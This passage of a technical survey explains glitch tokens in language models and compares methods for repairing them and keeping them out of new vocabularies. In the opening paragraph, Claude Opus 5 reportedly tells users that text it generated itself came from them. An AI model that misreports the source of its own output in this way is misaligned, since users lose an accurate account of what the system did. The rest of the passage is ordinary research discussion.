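In late July 2026, users found that the prompt "see the below —", with nothing after it, made Claude Opus 5 produce stories, letters or conversations between a user and an assistant. According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, asking for a "math proof below" or a "story below" produced a proof or a story. When users asked Claude why it had written the text, it consistently claimed that the text had come from them. The model most likely treated the message as unfinished and continued it, as a base model would.

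The trigger also varied too much to be a single faulty token. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) cites an analysis in which prompts ending in three hyphens or two hash signs worked reliably, while those ending in a long dash did not. Hyphens and hash signs are extremely common in training text. One reader of *Opus 5 Glitch Text* suspected that the ending resembled a marker between training documents, which would explain the role of punctuation without requiring an under-trained token.

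Some users thought they were seeing other people's private messages. Nicholls considers this very unlikely, because the supposed messages were full of expressions Claude often uses and details from Nicholls's saved memories. Results varied between accounts, and one user failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through the API, the interface for programmers. From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger the behaviour reliably in Opus 5, possibly because Anthropic had changed something. Anthropic had not commented publicly. An auditor should therefore test a fixed version of a model through the API where possible and record the date.

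Other faults look similar but have different causes:

- **Faulty computation.** ChatGPT wrote nonsense for several hours in February 2024. OpenAI (2024) traced this to software that gave incorrect results on certain graphics processors, so the model chose the wrong token numbers. The fault affected ordinary text and ended with the repair.
- **Habits from training.** From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to incentives in training. The models used the word too often but did not misread it.
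- **Very long repetition.** Models that have to repeat one word many times can drift into unrelated text, even if the word is common. A repetition test should therefore ask for a single copy.

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes repetition in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that GPT-6 Astra repaired, rather than in GPT-6 itself. Qwen reasoned in circles until it reached the length limit on 93% of the problems in a mathematics test. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, which reduced this to 33.1% and raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1%. The original Qwen model already scored 44–52% with its long reasoning mode switched off. The vocabulary was the same in both modes, so a faulty entry is unlikely to have caused the repetition.

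The closest evidence for GPT-6 is 爱范儿's October test, in which ChatGPT failed to repeat the spam tokens. OpenAI had released GPT-6 models by then, but 爱范儿 does not say which model it tested.

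## Repairing glitch tokens and keeping them out of new vocabularies

Retraining a finished model to fix a few thousand vocabulary entries would cost far too much, so researchers have tried to repair glitch tokens by changing the model's internal values, the token's embedding, a few of the weights, or the token numbers in the prompt. A developer who has not yet trained the model has more options, several of them cheap.

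### Repairs inside the model

The detection tool GlitchProber also attempts repairs. Zhang and colleagues found that glitch tokens produce unusual values in a model's later layers, so the tool tries to return those values to normal. According to *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026), it looks for neurons that are active for at least 99% of normal tokens, or inactive for at least 99%, and moves them towards their usual levels when the prompt contains a glitch token.

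In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, this repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models. The modest rate is unsurprising because typical values may make the model behave more normally, but they contain no information about how a particular token is spelled.

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced together with the GlitchQuiz tests, changes the token's embedding and needs no training. It mixes the vector $e$ of a glitch token with those of normal tokens nearby:

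$$e' = (1-\alpha)\,e + \alpha\,n,$$

where $n$ combines one to ten neighbours and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If no mixture passes the behavioural tests, the token keeps its old vector. In a tied model, the edit also affects how readily the model writes the token.

Fan and colleagues' GlitchCleaner adds a small trainable correction to the weights of the later layers. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. With their settings, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

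$$W' = W + \lambda AB,$$

where $A$ has only four columns and $B$ only four rows. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $A$ and $B$ together have 32,768 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The switch $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the original model handles all other prompts.

GlitchCleaner repaired an average of 86.88% of glitch tokens across five models. But Fan and colleagues trained the correction on the same tokens and prompt wording that they used to find the failures, and they don't mention testing it on held-out tokens. Some of the repairs may therefore be memorised answers.

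Changes inside a model can also harm its other abilities. In Fan and colleagues' tests, GlitchProber reduced Yi-6B-Chat's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.71 to 11.22. With GlitchCleaner, the score was 40.49.

### Deleting a merge

Changing the tokenizer can work around a glitch token without changing the model's weights. If the tokenizer never produces the token, the model receives the same string split into smaller tokens, which it may handle better. The obvious way is to delete the merge that creates the token.

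In their work on GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues tried this on two models. A token counted as fixed only if it then passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Glitch rate before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Glitch rate after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

The deletions left both models with more glitch tokens than before. In Llama, the deletions fixed about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300, because the tokenizer builds many longer, normal tokens from glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without that merge, "Infrastructure" becomes three tokens, and the model fails on a word it used to handle correctly.

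The software avoids this damage if it splits a token only when the tokenizer's final output contains it. It then splits "rastructure" on its own but leaves "infrastructure" whole. Undoing the last merge in this way fixed 38–44% of the glitch tokens in three models. Using smaller pieces did not reliably fix more, and even splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed only 48–54%.

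### Finding the best split for each token

GlitchPatch therefore searches for a separate replacement for each glitch token. An 11-letter string such as "rastructure" has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible splits, though most of them would need pieces that are not in the vocabulary. The search works as follows:

1. Find the ways to build the string from normal tokens, including splits that BPE itself would never produce.
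2. Rank these splits with a cheap score, and keep the best eight.
3. Put each of the eight into full prompts. Discard any that fail one of three basic checks, then compare the rest on 12 further prompts.
4. Test the winner on four new prompts. If it fails any of them, keep the original token.
5. Store the winning split in a table. When the token later appears in a prompt, replace its number with the numbers of the pieces.

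The cheap score for a split into pieces $v_1, \dots, v_k$ is

$$J = \sum_j f(v_j) + 0.5 \sum_j f(v_{j-1}, v_j) + 0.02\,(k-1),$$

where $f$ is the share of a few short tests that the model fails for a piece or for a neighbouring pair. Lower is better. Suppose that a split has two pieces, that one of them fails a third of its tests, and that the pair does too. Its score is 0.33 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.52. A split into three pieces with no failures scores 0.04 and ranks ahead of it, despite being longer.

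The comparison in step 3 uses

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{k-1}{8}.$$

Here $m_+$ is the number of prompts that the model passed with the original token, $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failures that the split corrects, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of passes that it spoils. The split's score, $U$, must be above 0.05. Suppose the model passed six prompts with the original token, and a two-piece split corrects five failures but spoils one pass. Then $U$ is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.003 = 0.08, narrowly above the threshold. If the split spoiled two passes, $U$ would be negative.

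On average over ten models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens, and the share of the vocabulary that failed fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. Tang and colleagues ran the other three methods on the same models:

| Method | What it changes | Tokens fixed | Preparation | Extra response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GlitchProber | internal values | 24.63% | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | the token's embedding | 58.39% | 4.3 hours | none |
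| GlitchCleaner | weights in later layers | 70.73% | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | token numbers in the prompt | 85.10% | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model, but its developers ran the comparison, and the older methods did much better in their own developers' tests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues report a fix rate of 95.09% for GlitchCleaner, while Tang and colleagues found 68.07%. The test by Tang and colleagues is harder because a token has to pass three tasks instead of one.

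GlitchPatch also broke no normal tokens, because it never changes how the tokenizer encodes them. The more realistic risk is that it could harm tokens on the glitch list that worked well enough in ordinary text, since a token is listed even if the model only miscounts its letters. This seems to be rare. Across the 489 questions in four general benchmarks that contained a replaced token, the replacement corrected five answers and made two correct answers wrong.

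The gains were larger when the answer depended on the token. On the three everyday tasks described earlier, average accuracy across five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. Glitch tokens can also lead models to give unsafe answers, and Tang and colleagues found that repairing the tokens makes these answers much rarer.

About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, such as single bytes, have no usable split. In most of the other failures, the best split scored too low. Lowering the minimum score to zero would raise the fix rate from 87.50% to 90.23%, but the accepted splits would be less stable. The table also works for only one version of a model, so the developer has to rebuild it after any further training.

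A bigger limitation is that GlitchPatch changes only the model's input. It would not stop ChatGPT from adding a gambling phrase to an answer when the prompt doesn't contain one. To prevent that, a developer could set the logit of the phrase's token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The model could still write the phrase as several smaller tokens, but it would have to generate each of them in turn.

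### What the repairs imply about the cause

GlitchPatch does not change the characters in the prompt or the model's weights. If the model fails on a string as one token but succeeds when the same string is split into several tokens, its layers can process the string. The problem must then lie in the information that the single token supplies, or in how the layers respond to it. One would expect this if the token's input vector were under-trained.

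Smaller tokens also make spelling and counting easier, but this cannot be the main reason GlitchPatch works, because it still fixed 82.24% of the tokens that failed the repetition task. Splitting a token does not always help. "Infrastructure" got worse when it was split, and the simplest splits fixed only about 40% of glitch tokens. For a split to work, the pieces have to be familiar to the model, and probably familiar as a sequence too.

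The single tokens also seem to convey less meaning than their pieces. Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token, which were identical with and without the repair. The repair reduced the prediction loss by an average of 3.8%, a small change, but the text before the glitch token already helps the model predict what follows.

Splitting a token differently could also help when a frequent token fails for another reason, so a model's success with the pieces does not show that the original token was rare. One could test whether splitting helps rare tokens more than common ones that fail the same task.

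GlitchEdit comes closer to testing whether position matters, because it moves a glitch token's vector towards those of its normal neighbours. Its fix rate of 58.39% shows that moving the vector can be enough to repair a token. However, the edit changes the vector's length, direction and content together, and GlitchEdit keeps only the edits that work. The neighbours' vectors are also unlikely to contain the token's exact spelling. The vectors of the tokens it repairs may therefore have already held most of the necessary information, but in a form that the later layers could not use.

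### Removing leftover pieces from a finished model

Some of the tokens that GlitchPatch replaces are leftovers from merging. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, remove such pieces from existing models altogether. To find them, they encode a large sample of text and calculate

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2},$$

where $F_1$ is how often the piece remains on its own and $F_2$ is how often it ends up inside a longer token. In the OpenWebText counts given earlier, " practition" remains 13 times and disappears into longer tokens 24,588 times, so $R$ is about 0.0005.

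Useful prefixes and short words also occur mostly inside longer tokens, so a low value alone does not justify removal. Sun and colleagues therefore check which tokens appear next to each piece, and remove it only if its neighbours are predictable on at least one side. For example, only a few endings can follow " includ", but almost anything can follow "re" or "import". By this test, leftover pieces make up 4% (BLOOM) to 10% (Gemma 3) of the English part of each of six vocabularies.

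LiteToken avoids the "Infrastructure" problem by running all the original merges first and splitting only the leftover pieces that remain at the end. It then tries to merge the fragments again. For example, Qwen's tokenizer encodes " corruptions" as " cor" and "ruptions". LiteToken splits "ruptions" and ends up with " corruption" and "s".

LiteToken's measured gains and losses are small. Sun and colleagues tested the models without any further training, using sentences that contained at least one leftover piece. For Qwen3, these sentences needed 1.5% more tokens. Qwen3-8B's score on SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 0.833 to 0.829. Leftover pieces appear mostly in misspelled words. On questions with deliberate misspellings, the original model scored 1.78 points lower than on the correctly spelled versions, and LiteToken reduced this loss to 0.82 points.

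Removing the pieces also saves memory. Sun and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the vocabulary is useless, it wastes 2.6% of the parameters in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.5% in one with 32 billion. LiteToken does not address tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp", which have not been merged into longer tokens.

### Counting every token before training

Once training starts, mistakes in the vocabulary are hard to undo. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) therefore calls for clearer text preparation standards, quality control of tokens and automatic detection of anomalies. The most basic check is to encode the model's training text and count how often each token occurs.

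*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) reports such a count for LightningLM, a family of models with up to 120 billion parameters. Some vocabulary entries never occurred in the text. These included tokens for tab indentation and Windows line endings, which earlier processing had removed from the code, and tokens for the native digits of Indian scripts.

Shravan changed the training text rather than the vocabulary. He made about 4.7 million replacements to change Arabic digits next to Indian scripts into those scripts' own digits. He also added code from sources where the tabs and line endings are normal, such as operating-system kernels and firmware. Every affected token then appeared in training.

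Altering the text takes little compute compared with a training run, but it teaches the model an unusual habit if people who write in these scripts mostly use Arabic digits. When a token has no natural use in the training text, removing it from the vocabulary seems better than inventing examples.

As a second safeguard, LightningLM calculates each token's input vector from the token's bytes and their positions, using one trained projection, instead of learning a separate vector for every entry. Even a token that never occurs in the training data therefore gets an input vector that reflects its spelling, but the model still has no examples of when to output it.

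After any change to the vocabulary, the developer should also decode and re-encode every token to find unreachable ones. With this check, Fan and colleagues found 224 unreachable tokens among the 32,000 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Careless pruning can create more. For example, if a developer removes "rastructure" and its merge but keeps "Infrastructure", the longer token may become unreachable. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) avoids this by removing only tokens that are not part of any longer token, then checking whether their pieces can now be removed too.

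### Small trial runs

Counting how often a token occurs doesn't show whether a model learns it. A developer can test that by training a small model with the new vocabulary and looking for under-trained tokens. Chizhov and colleagues did this to compare tokenizers for program code. Each trial model had 100 million parameters and trained on 15.7 billion tokens, using two graphics processors.

A trial this short will flag some tokens that the full model would learn. A token that accounts for one in a billion tokens of the training text would occur about 16 times in the trial, but 15,000 times in a full run on 15 trillion tokens. Trials are therefore most useful for comparing two vocabularies, or for finding tokens that never occur because of a processing mistake.

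### Limiting strings from a single source

Chizhov and colleagues tested a way to keep repetitive text out of the vocabulary. Ordinary BPE chooses merges only by the frequency $F$ of each pair. In their code data, this produced tokens such as "PHPFHIR", which occurred in a single project but was among the first 5,000 merges. Their method also uses the number of projects $R$ and the number of programming languages $L$ that contain the pair.

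One version ranks pairs by $F \log R$. Suppose one pair occurs 10,000 times in one project and another occurs 500 times across 50 projects. Ordinary BPE would merge the first pair. Since $\log 1 = 0$, the new rule gives that pair a score of 0 and the other a score of about 1,956. With $\log(R+1)$ instead, the first pair would still win, by 6,931 to 1,966. The choice matters in practice:

| Rule for choosing merges | Under-trained tokens, of 646 tested | Bytes per token in new code | Entries used in new code |
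| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $F$ (ordinary BPE) | 640 | 3.623 | 29,240 |
| $F \log(R+1)$ | 202 | 3.641 | 30,876 |
| $F \log R$ | 72 | 3.643 | 31,066 |
| $F$, skipping pairs found in fewer than four languages | 52 | 3.623 | 31,416 |
| $F \log R \cdot L$ | 44 | 3.642 | 31,567 |

The vocabulary with the fewest under-trained tokens also encoded new code slightly more compactly than ordinary BPE did, because strings from a single project had been taking up space that more useful tokens could fill. The finished tokenizer encodes text by the same procedure as an ordinary one, so it needs no special software. Very strict limits can leave too few merges to fill the vocabulary, as happened in a test on a single programming language that required every pair to occur in at least 30 projects.

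Chizhov and colleagues tested only code, but they suggest that documents or books could take the place of projects in ordinary text. The choice of unit would matter because names from Reddit's counting forum could appear on thousands of pages. A limit based on pages might let them through, while one based on websites would not. Neither limit would reliably stop gambling spam that appears on many sites. To stop that, a developer needs to clean the text before training the tokenizer.

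### Leaving out pieces that merging makes redundant

The 44 remaining tokens in the best trial were mostly pieces of common words, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN" and "trieve" from "retrieve". Limits on sources cannot remove them, because the full words appear in many projects.

Picky BPE, which Chizhov and others described in *BPE Gets Picky* (2024), removes such pieces while it builds the vocabulary. Whenever it merges a pair of tokens, it calculates the share of each token's occurrences that the merge absorbs, and drops any token whose share is above a chosen threshold. In the OpenWebText counts, the merge into " practitioners" absorbs only about 60% of the occurrences of " practition", so Picky BPE would keep " practition" at a threshold of 90%. The later merge into " practitioner" absorbs 99.9% of the remaining occurrences, so Picky BPE would then remove " practition".

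*Scaffold-BPE* (2024) keeps these pieces so the tokenizer can build longer tokens from them, but the tokenizer never passes them to the model. *BPE Gets Picky*, the paper that introduced Picky BPE, criticizes this method for having no setting for how many pieces to hide. It also reports that the method's way of splitting the hidden pieces makes the encoding less accurate and less compact.

After BPE finishes, *Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) counts how often each token remains in the encoded text. It keeps rare tokens only as internal merge steps and fills their places in the vocabulary with further merges. At the strictest setting, 2.2–2.9% of the learned tokens became internal steps in vocabularies of 8,000 to 18,000 entries. When Shao tested each tokenizer on its own training text, the encoded text became 0.27–0.36% shorter. Adding 2,000 entries instead would shorten it by about 1.5–3.8%.

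The gain in compactness is therefore small, and the main reason to remove leftover pieces is that the model cannot learn them well. Filling the freed places with new tokens also seems important. Shao cites earlier translation experiments in which researchers removed rare tokens without replacing them. This did not consistently improve results and sometimes made them much worse.

*AdaptBPE* (2026) similarly distinguishes merges that produce visible tokens from merges that serve only as steps, and uses this distinction to adapt an existing tokenizer to a specialised kind of text. All these methods need a modified encoder. In Chizhov and colleagues' comparison on code, Picky BPE took more than 100 times as long as ordinary BPE to encode the test data, although they note that this depends on the software. Picky BPE also used slightly fewer of its entries, 28,673 compared with 29,240. Combining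 it with limits on sources might remove both kinds of unwanted token, but Chizhov and colleagues did not test this.

### Varying the splits during training

A developer can also keep the leftover pieces and train the model on them more often. BPE-Dropout, a method from 2020, skips some merges at random during training, so the model sees the same word split in different ways. If each merge had a 10% chance of being skipped, " practitioner" would sometimes be split into " practition" and "er". Based on the OpenWebText counts, the model might then see " practition" more than a thousand times instead of 13.

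BPE-Dropout, which splits words at random during training, would break the training text into more tokens, so processing it would take more compute. It would not help with strings that are missing from the training text, because no random split of other words will produce " SolidGoldMagikarp". According to Shao, BPE-Dropout made some translation models more robust, but those results do not show how many glitch tokens it would prevent in a large language model.

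### Models that read bytes

The most radical solution is to have no learned vocabulary. A byte-level model reads and writes the 256 possible byte values, so it has no separate vector for " SolidGoldMagikarp" that could be under-trained. Even if its training data contained nothing about a rare name, the model would still receive every letter of it.

Working directly on bytes takes more computation, because a text has several times as many bytes as tokens. Newer designs reduce this computation by grouping bytes inside the model. As *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) explains, an encoder combines neighbouring bytes into groups, a large central network processes the groups, and a decoder turns the results into predictions for single bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) reports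 that this model performs comparably to BPE models at 8 billion parameters.

H-Net, the design in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide text. Three versions started out worse than a Transformer with GPT-2's tokenizer but overtook it after 200 billion, 100 billion and 30 billion bytes of training. The last of these grouped text in two stages.

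*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (November 2026) was less favourable to byte-level models. It trained a byte-level model and a BPE model with 350 million parameters and the same depth and width. The BPE model predicted text, code and mathematics better, needing 4.9–9.3% fewer bits per byte. It also did better on factual recall and two multiple-choice tests, and the two models tied on several others. The byte-level model was better at manipulating characters, as expected.

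The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the model in the later comparison divided text into groups of fixed size, whereas H-Net learns where to divide it. *Dynamic Chunking* found that learned divisions worked better than other ways of grouping. Still, a developer who switched to bytes only to avoid glitch tokens would need a new architecture and might get worse predictions. Counting the tokens and rebuilding a faulty vocabulary before training would take much less work.
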